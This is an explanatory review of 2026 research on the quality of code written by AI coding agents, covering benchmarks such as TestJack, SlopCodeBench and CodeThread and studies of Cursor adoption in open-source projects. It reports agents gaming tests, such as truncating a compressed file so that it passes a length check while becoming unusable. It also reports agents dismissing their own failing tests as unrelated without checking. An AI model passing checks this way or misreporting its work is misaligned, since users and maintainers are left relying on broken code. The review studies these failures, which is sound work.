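Yao and colleagues measured how often code that passes a benchmark's tests still breaks a requirement of the task. Their system, TestJack, has an AI agent split the task description into separate requirements, look for ones the solution may violate, and write new tests for them. It keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes. A reviewing agent then checks that the task calls for the behaviour being tested. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of the new tests.

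One task required a compressed file to be smaller than another, and the official test compared only their lengths. The agent's code passed the test by cutting the end off the file when it was too long, which made the file impossible to decompress.

The failure rate was 43.5% on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks with handwritten tests, and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, an older set that professional developers had screened. These rates differ too much to support a single rate for agents' work in general. AI agents also judged what each task required, although anyone can rerun the tests behind those judgements.

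Agents show the same weakness in security work. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,030 runs in which agents wrote security-sensitive code or repaired known vulnerabilities. It confirmed 170 cases where the code passed the available checks but was still insecure. In nearly half of these, the agent left out a protection the task called for. Some of the systems split the work between agents acting as planner, programmer and reviewer. Often the plan omitted the protection, the programmer followed the plan and the reviewer didn't catch the omission. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and the researchers picked tasks to find varied failures, so 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how often current agents fail this way.

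Having agents write more tests may not prevent these defects, because the tests can have the same gaps as the specification. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents written requirements but not the code that implemented them, then ran the agents' tests on the real program and on deliberately broken versions of it. With the best-performing setup, 82.8% of the tests ran and passed on the real program, but only 33.8% also caught every fault that the developers' own tests caught. At least 90% of the tests that passed but missed faults did so where the requirement was ambiguous about the starting conditions or didn't state the expected result. Switching from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to the more expensive GPT-6 Sol multiplied the cost by 4.9, yet the share of adequate tests fell by 2.5 points.

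## SlopCodeBench, a test of agents that extend their own code

In Foresight-SWE, each agent made one change to a project that people had written. In everyday use, agents often build on their own earlier code, including any mistakes in it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on this kind of work. None completed any problem without failing a test, and their code usually became more repetitive and tangled as it grew.

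The first version of the benchmark, from March 2026, had 20 problems divided into 93 stages, called checkpoints. The figures below come from the paper's second version, which covers 36 problems and 196 checkpoints.

### One program, five sets of requirements

At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives new requirements and its code so far, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specification covers only what a user of the program would see, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides how to organise the code and never sees the tests.

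One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression (a pattern of characters).
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Search by the structure of the code. For example, `$X == $X` must find any comparison of something with itself, whatever its name.
4. Select code by further rules and fix matches automatically.
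5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

A program that treats files as plain text can handle the first two checkpoints, but for the third it has to break code into its grammatical parts. An agent that built everything around text search must then rewrite much of the program or add a second method alongside the old one. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through its first version has to revise that logic at the second and fifth checkpoints. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues reproduce, a function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with a separate branch for each kind of rule.

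### Verbosity and structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues measured code quality in two ways, both independent of whether the code worked. The first, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. A line that does both counts once.

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which rises by one with each extra `if`. Each function has a mass:

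mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has two functions, the first with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and the second with 64 lines and a complexity of 5. Their masses are 20 × √100 = 200 and 5 × √64 = 40. Only the first function's complexity exceeds 10, so erosion is 200 ÷ 240, or about 83%.

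If a developer split the larger function into four, each 25 lines long with a complexity of 5, erosion would fall to zero. The program would make about as many decisions as before, but no single function would contain many of them. Erosion measures how concentrated the complexity is, so a low score does not mean that a program is simple.

### Few checkpoints fully solved

The strictest score counts a checkpoint as solved only if the program passes all its tests and those of every earlier checkpoint. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of checkpoints. When Orlanski and colleagues ignored the tests from earlier checkpoints, its score rose to 28.1%. It passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly, at 66.8% of checkpoints. As in Foresight-SWE, the agents usually built the main functionality but missed cases around it.

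Newer models have improved only a little. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the work, runs a leaderboard on its page *SlopCode Bench*. In late November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict score there, at 16.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol led on each checkpoint's own tests with 32.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 led on core tests with 74.0%. The leaderboard did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### How the code changed

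Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. On the forge problem, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced it with its own loop, which handled seven options through seven nearly identical pairs of branches. The function had 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92.

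Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' programs averaged 44% verbosity and 68% erosion, compared with 19% and 34% for the projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects, compared with 77% for the agents. The difference was smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of the projects.

However, the agents and the projects' developers were writing different software. The agents built new programs and took on a new set of requirements at every checkpoint, while the researchers sampled up to 30 changes from each project's history. The paper reports that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps involve different amounts of work. High verbosity can also have causes other than neglect. Transformers, a popular library of AI models, scored 45% for verbosity because it has a separate implementation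 for each family of models.

### Paying for cleaner code

Three OpenAI models also attempted the problems with prompts about code quality. An "anti-slop" prompt contained instructions to avoid giant functions, needless checks and other bad habits. With it, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A "plan-first" prompt, with instructions to plan before writing any code and refactor afterwards, had similar effects. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average. In most cases the code started cleaner but then deteriorated about as fast as it did without the prompts.

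Customers can also pay for more reasoning. The leaderboard has results for three recent models at two levels of effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model spends:

| Model and effort | Strict score | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | | | | |
| Medium | 14.8% | $1.33 | 70.1% | 22.9% |
| Extra high | 16.3% | $3.87 | 55.9% | 15.8% |
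| **Claude Opus 5.5** | | | | |
| Medium | 14.3% | $0.99 | 70.0% | 34.7% |
| Extra high | 12.8% | $4.17 | 49.5% | 24.0% |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | | | | |
| Medium | 15.3% | $1.25 | 78.9% | 39.1% |
| Extra high | 13.3% | $2.64 | 75.4% | 36.3% |

All three models wrote cleaner code at a higher effort setting, which cost two to four times as much. At that setting, GPT-6 Astra's code was less verbose than the average human project. But the programs were about as likely to fail. The strict scores changed by only three or four checkpoints out of 196, and two of the three models scored lower.

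### How errors carry over

A strict score falls partly because of how it is calculated, since one failed test at the second checkpoint counts against every later checkpoint. Other benchmarks show more clearly how an early mistake affects later work.

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-STEP, a benchmark that groups 963 pull requests from six Python projects into 168 sequences. Agents attempted each pull request either from clean code written by the project's developers or on top of their own changes from earlier in the sequence. Success rates were up to 20 percentage points higher when they started from the developers' code. Shastry and colleagues attribute this gap to the effects of earlier faulty or inefficient code. Agents working through a sequence also had a longer conversation to deal with and had to keep passing the tests from earlier steps,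 which may explain some of the gap.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows single features as they grow, using 73 tasks from the histories of real projects. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for files. The second command calls the first, so a mistake in the first can break both. Nobody tells the agent whether it has passed a stage.

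Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages and producing finished features that worked 49.3% of the time. Agents got the next stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed and 22.6% of the time after one that failed. Defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the later failures. Agents broke something that already worked much less often.

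In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Three AI models made these judgements by reading the agents' records, and a researcher who checked 60 of the judgements agreed with 56. The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether the new behaviour was correct. It was correct in 52.7% of the stages that agents finished with their own tests passing, and in 45.2% of those they finished with a failing test. Agents dismissed most of these failing tests as unrelated or as older problems. They did this 321 times, but they had run the same test on the stage's starting code to check in only 23 of those cases.

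Telling agents about their failures helps only modestly. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models up to two chances to correct each stage after a report of what was wrong. The share of tasks completed rose from 51.6% to 64.1%, but only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct. This is far below the 91.2% of known defects that agents fixed in Foresight-SWE, partly because a stage counted as correct only when everything requested so far worked. About a fifth of successful repairs left another requirement unmet.

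### Bad structure or earlier mistakes

SlopCodeBench offers little evidence that poor structure caused the later failures. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was practically zero (−0.018), and changing the complexity limit to 8 or 12 did not alter that conclusion. The anti-slop prompt also cut erosion sharply without raising the strict score of any of the three OpenAI models. But the prompt may have had other effects that hid a benefit from lower erosion, such as discouraging checks that the program needed.

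A more direct test is to give an agent the same task twice, starting once from its own earlier code and once from human code. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents working on their own code failed to fix 663 later bugs, but they fixed 318 of those bugs when they started from the correct human code. *ChainSWE* attributes all 318 failures to the agents' accumulated errors. Some were probably due to chance, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next even from identical code.

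Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed for this variation in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and made 1,996 paired comparisons, using five coding systems and two models. On the first change, where both runs started from the same code, success rates differed by 1.8 percentage points. On later changes, agents' success rate was 5.6 points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. When all earlier tests also had to pass, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own.

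Almost all of this loss came from code that was already wrong. In 68% of the comparisons, the agent's own code failed earlier tests before the new task began. Agents rarely repaired it, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the agent's code passed all earlier tests, agents succeeded 56.6% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers', a difference small enough to be due to chance.

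The technical debt that did harm in this experiment was incorrect code, not code that was hard to change. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests pass before they finish, which is possible only if someone has written those tests. The agents in the experiment could not see the tests, and for 108 of the 300 changes the researchers had to write tests themselves because the developers' commits contained no suitable ones.

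The changes were also small. The typical change altered 17 lines in a project of about 1,700, and each sequence had only three changes. Poor structure may make code harder to extend only after more changes, as it could in a SlopCodeBench program that goes through eight sets of requirements.

There is also little evidence here that badly structured code made agents much more expensive to run. Pan and colleagues found that, on the 325 tasks agents solved from both starting points, the agents used about 3% more tokens when they started from their own code. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but the programs also grew. The cost of the next checkpoint correlated more strongly with the number of lines in the program (0.50) than with erosion (0.17).

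## CodeThread, a comparison of building on agent code and on human code

Pan and colleagues found that agents extended agent code about as well as developers' code when the agent code passed every earlier test. CodeThread, an experiment with more tasks and programming languages, also kept only agent code that passed the existing tests, but agents still did worse building on it than on human code. Both results could be right if some tests don't cover behaviour that later changes depend on. Maintainers, who decide what a project merges, also object to a good deal of code that passes its tests.

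### What maintainers turn down

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). Most had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one, would have rejected roughly half of those that passed.

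That estimate adjusts for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the share of tasks with a mergeable change was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

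Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, and METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the complaints. On the other hand, the maintainers overlooked missing tests, which they would normally ask for. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

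FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is a harder benchmark of the same kind for newer models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers write for each task, covering behaviour, style and project conventions. Some criteria are blockers, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* defines as problems a maintainer would treat as a hard stop in review. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted share of the points.

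Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, down from 54.6% on the old version. The six models that Cognition lists were within eight points of each other on the old version but ranged from 23.9% to 45.5% on the new one. The score combines the share of tasks on which a model clears every blocker with the points it earns on those tasks, so a model that cleared every blocker on 60% of tasks and earned 80% of the points on those would score 48%. The score for Opus 5.5 is therefore not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge.

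When maintainers reject working code for poor quality, they do so partly because they expect it to cause trouble later. CodeThread checks for that trouble by having an agent build on the code.

### One task, two starting points

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built CodeThread from existing benchmark tasks. Each task includes an issue to resolve, the project's code at the time and tests for the fix. The researchers removed the bodies of one or more functions, leaving only their names and inputs. An AI model described what the missing code should do, and an agent rewrote it from that description. The project's original code served as the human version.

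The agent's version stayed in the experiment only if it passed every test of existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the issue, meaning it did not already contain the fix. The same agent then tried to resolve the issue twice, starting once from the agent's version and once from the human version. It had the same instructions and tests both times, so any consistent difference in its resolve rate should come from the code it started with.

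The researchers drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. Their main comparison uses only the 406 tasks on which all four models' restored code met both conditions. The table gives the resolve rate on agent code minus the rate on human code, in percentage points.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
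| SWE-Bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All tasks (406) | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Across all four models, agents resolved 51.2% of the issues when they started from human code and 45.8% when they started from agent code. The largest fall, 13.1 points, was on SWE-Bench Pro, where a fix often spans several files. GPT-5 showed no overall fall, resolving 187 of the 406 issues from either starting point. The FeatBench differences mean little, because GPT-5's fall of 12.5 points there is only two tasks and Claude's gain is one. Every difference on SWE-Bench Multilingual is also a single task.

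Each agent made only one attempt from each starting point, so luck decided some of the outcomes. The tasks that each model qualified for gave more than 2,500 comparisons in total, and the two attempts had different outcomes in 454 of them. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64.3% of those 454, and only on the agent code in the other 35.7%. The split should be close to even if it made no difference who wrote the code. The difference is about 130 comparisons, or roughly one in 20 of the total.

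### Drift in how code handles errors

Patel, Hou and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a case changes the odds of an outcome, to look for what predicted whether human or agent code would win. They compared the agent's restored code with the original on four standard measures: cyclomatic complexity, a similar measure that penalises nesting, a count of operators and the values they act on, and the number of executable lines. Differences on these measures did not help to predict which version would win.

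The abstract of *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, reports that complexity and verbosity rose more with agent code. Both findings could be true, because code can be more complex without the complexity causing the next change to fail. SlopCodeBench also found almost no relation between a program's structure and its success at the next checkpoint.

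A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handles bad input and errors. Patel, Hou and colleagues call such changes behavioural drift. An AI judge compared each restored function with the original and looked for added or removed checks, missing values silently replaced with a default, and errors raised or caught differently.

Drift of this kind multiplied the odds that only the human code would succeed by 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if the human code would otherwise succeed in 60% of the cases where only one version did, drift would raise that share to about 73%, which is a change in odds from 1.5 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1.

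The online shop can show how this happens. It has a table of delivery prices and a function that looks up the price for a country. An agent restores the function after its body has gone missing:

```python
# Original version
def delivery_price(country):
    return PRICES[country]

# Agent's version
def delivery_price(country):
    return PRICES.get(country, 0)
```

The shop's tests use only countries in the table, and both versions return the same price for those. For any other country, the original raises an error and the agent's version returns 0. A tool that measures cyclomatic complexity would give both versions the same score.

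The next task is to show "We don't deliver to your country" at the checkout. With the original function, an agent can catch the error and display the message. The other version never raises the error, so the same change has no effect and the shop offers free delivery to countries it doesn't serve. One test with an unlisted country would have exposed the difference before anyone built on the code.

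Some failures in CodeThread followed this pattern. In a C project, a function returned zero to tell the rest of the program that an operation had failed. The agent's version looked for certain words in the error message and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. The follow-on change kept this behavior, and its test failed. In a TypeScript project, an agent gave an option a "disabled" property that the original lacked, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. When the follow-on task called for another option, the agent gave it the same property, and all nine tests failed.

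But drift explains only part of the gap. The researchers examined 262 cases in which the attempt on human code succeeded, the attempt on agent code failed, and the restored version differed from the original in more than style. The AI judge traced 54 of the failures, or 20.6%, to a difference the agent introduced in the first step. It judged 195 unrelated to such differences, and their causes remain unknown. The regression as a whole also predicted the outcomes only weakly.

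The judge seems fairly reliable on the main distinction, whether the agent had changed the handling of input or errors. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 48 of them on this, although this person saw the judge's reasoning first. With a different AI model as judge, the odds ratio was 1.70 instead of 1.83.

Two other features predicted that only the human code would succeed: the task was relatively easy for the other models, and the agent added more lines in the follow-on change when it worked on agent code. The extra lines may be a symptom of the difficulty, for example if the agent was trying to work around something in the code it had inherited.

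### The original code's advantage

The human code in CodeThread has an advantage that has little to do with who wrote it, because developers wrote the issue, its fix and its tests with that code in front of them. A programmer who restored the same functions from the same descriptions might also have changed the error handling, but the experiment included no such programmers. It therefore compares original code with reconstructed code as much as it compares people with agents.

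The tests may add to this advantage because they can reject reasonable alternatives, as in Foresight-SWE. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change. In the shop, a test that checks for the original's error would fail a function that returned "no value" for an unlisted country, even if the checkout handled that properly. The models' training data may also have included the real fixes, which developers wrote for the original code.

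Human code had much the same advantage in Pan and colleagues' comparison, so that advantage does not explain why their result was different. Their tests may have been more thorough, because they wrote some themselves, while CodeThread relied on the tests in its benchmarks. An agent that restores a whole function also has more behaviour to get wrong than one making the small changes Pan and colleagues studied.

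CodeThread also leaves out the worst agent code, since it drops any version that fails existing tests. The paper says this selection kept a large majority of the tasks, but on SWE-Bench Verified only 186 to 233 of the 441 remained, depending on the model. A team that merged the failing versions would presumably have more trouble than these results suggest.

The experiment covers only two steps. In 85.9% of the 262 failures, the follow-on change left the agent's earlier difference untouched. Such differences could therefore accumulate over a longer series of changes, but nobody has tested this with CodeThread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may drift less. Agents also made every later change, so the results don't show how people would cope with the same code.

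### A trial with human developers

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily people could extend code that others had written with AI help. Its 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, participants added a feature to the recipe search, producing 39 valid solutions with AI assistants and 37 without.

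In the second phase, a randomised trial, new participants each received one of these solutions and had to extend the search again, this time without AI. Forty people completed the task on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

| | AI-assisted code | Code without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to complete | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
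| Mean perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a score from CodeScene, Borg's employer, that falls with the number and severity of code smells. Test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. None of the four differences was statistically significant. Among the code smells, people made an already complex function worse in 55% of the solutions that started from AI-assisted code, compared with 31% of the others, but they also removed such functions more often.

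Borg and colleagues report no consistent warning signs, which is weaker than showing that AI assistance does no harm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. They planned for 128 people in the second phase and got 75, which left a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times are also rough, because about half of participants took breaks or did not finish in one sitting, and many of them estimated their working time afterwards.

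Such a trial could easily miss an effect as small as CodeThread's average, so the two studies do not contradict each other. They also tested different ways of working. Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, when participants mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and they saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. One developer with 30 years' experience complained that the AI sometimes gave "hacky answers", but found that pointing them out was enough to get better code. In CodeThread, nobody reviewed the agent's first version before the next change.

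The trial has one clear advantage over CodeThread. Both versions of the recipe search were new code written by people for the same request, so neither was the original that the next task had been designed around. But the researchers did not randomly assign who used AI in the first phase. The people who used it already preferred to, and they included more beginners in Java. The researchers adjusted for skill and AI experience in part of their analysis and still found no clear effect on how long the next developer took.

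Borg and colleagues also counted only solutions that passed the acceptance tests, whereas CodeThread measured test failures. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase of Borg's study, 75 submitted a valid solution. Many of the others probably never started, but the results leave out anyone who failed because of odd behaviour in the code they inherited.

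## Cursor's effect on 806 open-source projects

CodeThread and Borg's trial each followed code through one further change, but technical debt builds up over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. On average, the projects added code much faster for two months and then lost that gain. Their code stayed more complex, and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) kept producing more warnings.

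### Dating each project's adoption

Developers can use Cursor without leaving any record in a project's history, but some add a configuration file with instructions for the AI, and GitHub records when they added it. He et al. dated adoption from the first commit that touched such a file. They found these files in 3,306 projects and kept those with at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), which removes most toy projects and coursework. This left 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025.

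The file shows that somebody on the project tried Cursor, but not how many people used it or whether they soon stopped. The results therefore average over heavy users, light users and people who gave up.

A project that takes up a new tool may already be growing quickly, so a before-and-after comparison would mislead. He and colleagues estimated how likely other GitHub projects were to adopt Cursor in a given month, using each project's age and past activity, including separate figures for each of the last six months. The monthly figures help distinguish a growing project from a shrinking one that is equally busy. They then matched each adopter with the three most similar projects in the same programming language. Some projects matched several adopters, and the final control group contained 1,380 projects.

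### Difference-in-differences

The researchers estimated Cursor's effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Warnings before | Warnings after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project that adopts Cursor | 200 | 312 | +56% |
| Average of similar projects without Cursor | 150 | 180 | +20% |

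If the first project's warnings had grown at the same rate as the others', it would have reached 200 × 1.2 = 240 warnings. It has 312, and 312 ÷ 240 = 1.3, so the estimated effect of Cursor is a 30% increase in warnings. The first project's higher starting count doesn't affect this estimate.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but the assumption is more plausible if the groups changed at similar rates before adoption. In their main analysis, He and colleagues found no significant divergence beforehand on any of their five measures.

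Because projects adopted Cursor in different months, later adopters could also serve as controls until they started using it. The researchers fitted a model to data from all the months in which projects were not yet using Cursor, used it to predict each adopter's results without the tool, and compared those predictions with the actual results.

### Two fast months, then more complex code

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted and made 55% more commits. In the second month, the gain in commits fell to 14.5%, and after that neither lines added nor commits showed a significant gain. The table shows the average effect over all months after adoption, first by the main method and then by an alternative that the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna devised.

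| Measure | Main estimate | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +53.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | −3.8% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | −0.3% (not significant) |

Complexity here means cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, summed over the whole codebase. The duplication result contrasts with the eightfold rise in duplicated blocks that GitClear reported.

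Under both methods, Cursor increased the amount of code, but the estimates of its effect on quality differ. The alternative method estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, often fewer than 100 projects, which He and colleagues say makes it less precise. But imprecision alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The standard errors in the paper imply that the upper limits of the alternative's 95% confidence intervals are about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, well below the main estimates. Also, only the main method adjusts for how a project's size and activity change after adoption. He and colleagues advise readers to treat the quality results with caution. A third, older method gives increases of 18% in warnings and 26% in complexity, but it can be biased when projects adopt at different times.

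Most of the additional warnings seem to concern style and upkeep. In a sample of 195,010 warnings, new ones about naming rose from 12 to 33 per project per month after adoption, and those about leftovers such as unused variables rose from 7 to 23. Warnings about logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7, and security warnings from 1.8 to 3.8. Warnings about the misuse of other software's interfaces fell. This part of the study has no control group, and project totals cannot show who wrote the faulty lines. Finding that out requires tracing problems to individual commits. Static analysis would also miss much of the incorrect behaviour that caused trouble in earlier experiments. It would not flag, for example, an online shop that wrongly gives unrated products a score of 0.

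### Growth or a decline in quality

A codebase that doubles in size usually gains warnings and total complexity, even if the new code is as good as the old. To separate growth from quality, He and colleagues ran a second analysis. They predicted each month's warnings or complexity from the previous month's level, the size of the codebase, the lines added that month and whether the project had adopted Cursor.

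Codebase size mattered most. A codebase that was 10% larger had about 8% more warnings, other things being equal. With size and pace held constant, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. He and colleagues conclude that projects using Cursor may not produce more warnings than other projects growing as fast, but that code written with it is inherently more complex.

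The second analysis also holds the previous month's complexity constant, so the 9% is an immediate effect that could build up over several months. The main method already made its own adjustment for lines of code, which should have removed some of the effect of growth from the 41.6%. For both reasons, the 9% is not the part of the 41.6% that growth cannot explain.

Growth makes more work for a project's maintainers even when quality holds steady, because somebody has to deal with the additional warnings. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on what the new code does, which the study did not measure.

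### How debt slows later work

He and colleagues then tested whether warnings and complexity in one month reduce the code added in the next. Causation could also run the other way, since a busy month can make code more complex. They therefore used figures from two and three months earlier to isolate the part of each measure that current events could not have influenced. This assumes that the older figures affect current work only through those measures.

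For code of a given size, multiplying complexity by *r* multiplies the next month's added lines by

*r*<sup>−0.718</sup>.

Doubling complexity therefore multiplies the number of lines by 2<sup>−0.718</sup> ≈ 0.61, a 39% reduction. For warnings, the exponent is −0.588, so doubling them means about 33% fewer lines. The paper's text reports larger reductions of 64.5% and 50.3%, but these do not follow from the coefficients in its results.

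In the same models, adopting Cursor multiplies the lines added by about 2.84. Complexity would cancel that gain if it grew until

*r*<sup>0.718</sup> = 2.84, which gives *r* ≈ 4.3.

To cancel out the increase in lines added with Cursor, complexity would have to rise by about 330%, or warnings by about 490%. They actually rose by 41.6% and 30.3%. A 41.6% rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22%, so a project using Cursor would still add more than twice as much code as it would without it.

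Technical debt therefore explains only a small part of why the speed gain disappeared after two months. He and colleagues call warnings and complexity "major factors" in the slowdown in their abstract, but accept in the discussion that debt alone probably cannot explain it. They suggest that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated when it struggled with harder work, and stopped using it. Consistent with this, projects were still adding code faster than predicted in months when somebody edited the Cursor configuration file, though people may be more likely to edit that file in busy months.

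The slowdown also seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench, where a program's structure had almost no relation to an agent's success at the next checkpoint. But the slowdown was in lines added, and a project can add fewer lines without failing at anything. People also did much of the work in the Cursor projects, and complex code may hinder them more than it hinders agents.

### Hidden AI use, small projects and older tools

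Some developers in the control group must also have used AI tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT, which often leave no trace in a project's files. The study therefore compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with programming without AI. Hidden use would make the two groups more alike and shrink the estimated effects. Among the Cursor adopters, He and colleagues found somewhat stronger effects in the 419 projects with no sign of other AI tools than in the 382 that may have used them.

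Most of the projects were small. Half had three contributors or fewer, and half had no more than 51 stars. In a project of that size, one enthusiastic person can multiply the month's output, and few colleagues can review it. The main results still held, though less strongly, when the researchers counted only months with at least ten commits. The researchers warn that results may differ at companies, which can require code review and keep employees using a tool that frustrates them.

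The tools studied are also old by now, since the data end in August 2025. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so the earliest adopters began with a version that could edit several files but not work as an agent. Projects that adopted Cursor after the agent became the default showed the same pattern, with slightly smaller effects on warnings and complexity. The smaller effects may mean that the tools had improved, but the later adopters may also have been different kinds of projects.

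### Replications with autonomous agents

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the analysis for agents that submit whole pull requests, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests. Most adopted agents between April and July 2025. Agents were the first AI tool to leave a trace in 401 of the projects, while the other 117 had already used an AI code editor.

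| Measure | Agents were the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.9% (not significant) | −0.9% (not significant) |

In projects whose first AI tool was an agent, the speed gain was still there six months later, unlike the gain from Cursor. Projects that already had an AI editor gained almost no speed, but their code also became more complex. Complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents may not have caused all of the rise. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning but see no consistent trend before adoption. They used the same main method as the Cursor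 study, so their results do not settle the disagreement between methods.

The effects varied widely between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these projects, separating those with files that configure AI tools, such as coding rules or descriptions of the architecture, from those without. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively.

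Those files may not have caused the difference. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified the projects as they stood in November 2025, so some may have added their files after adopting agents. Careful teams may also be more likely both to write rules and to keep their code simple. In the Cursor study, complexity rose by 41.6% even though all 806 projects had a configuration file, which is how He and colleagues found them.

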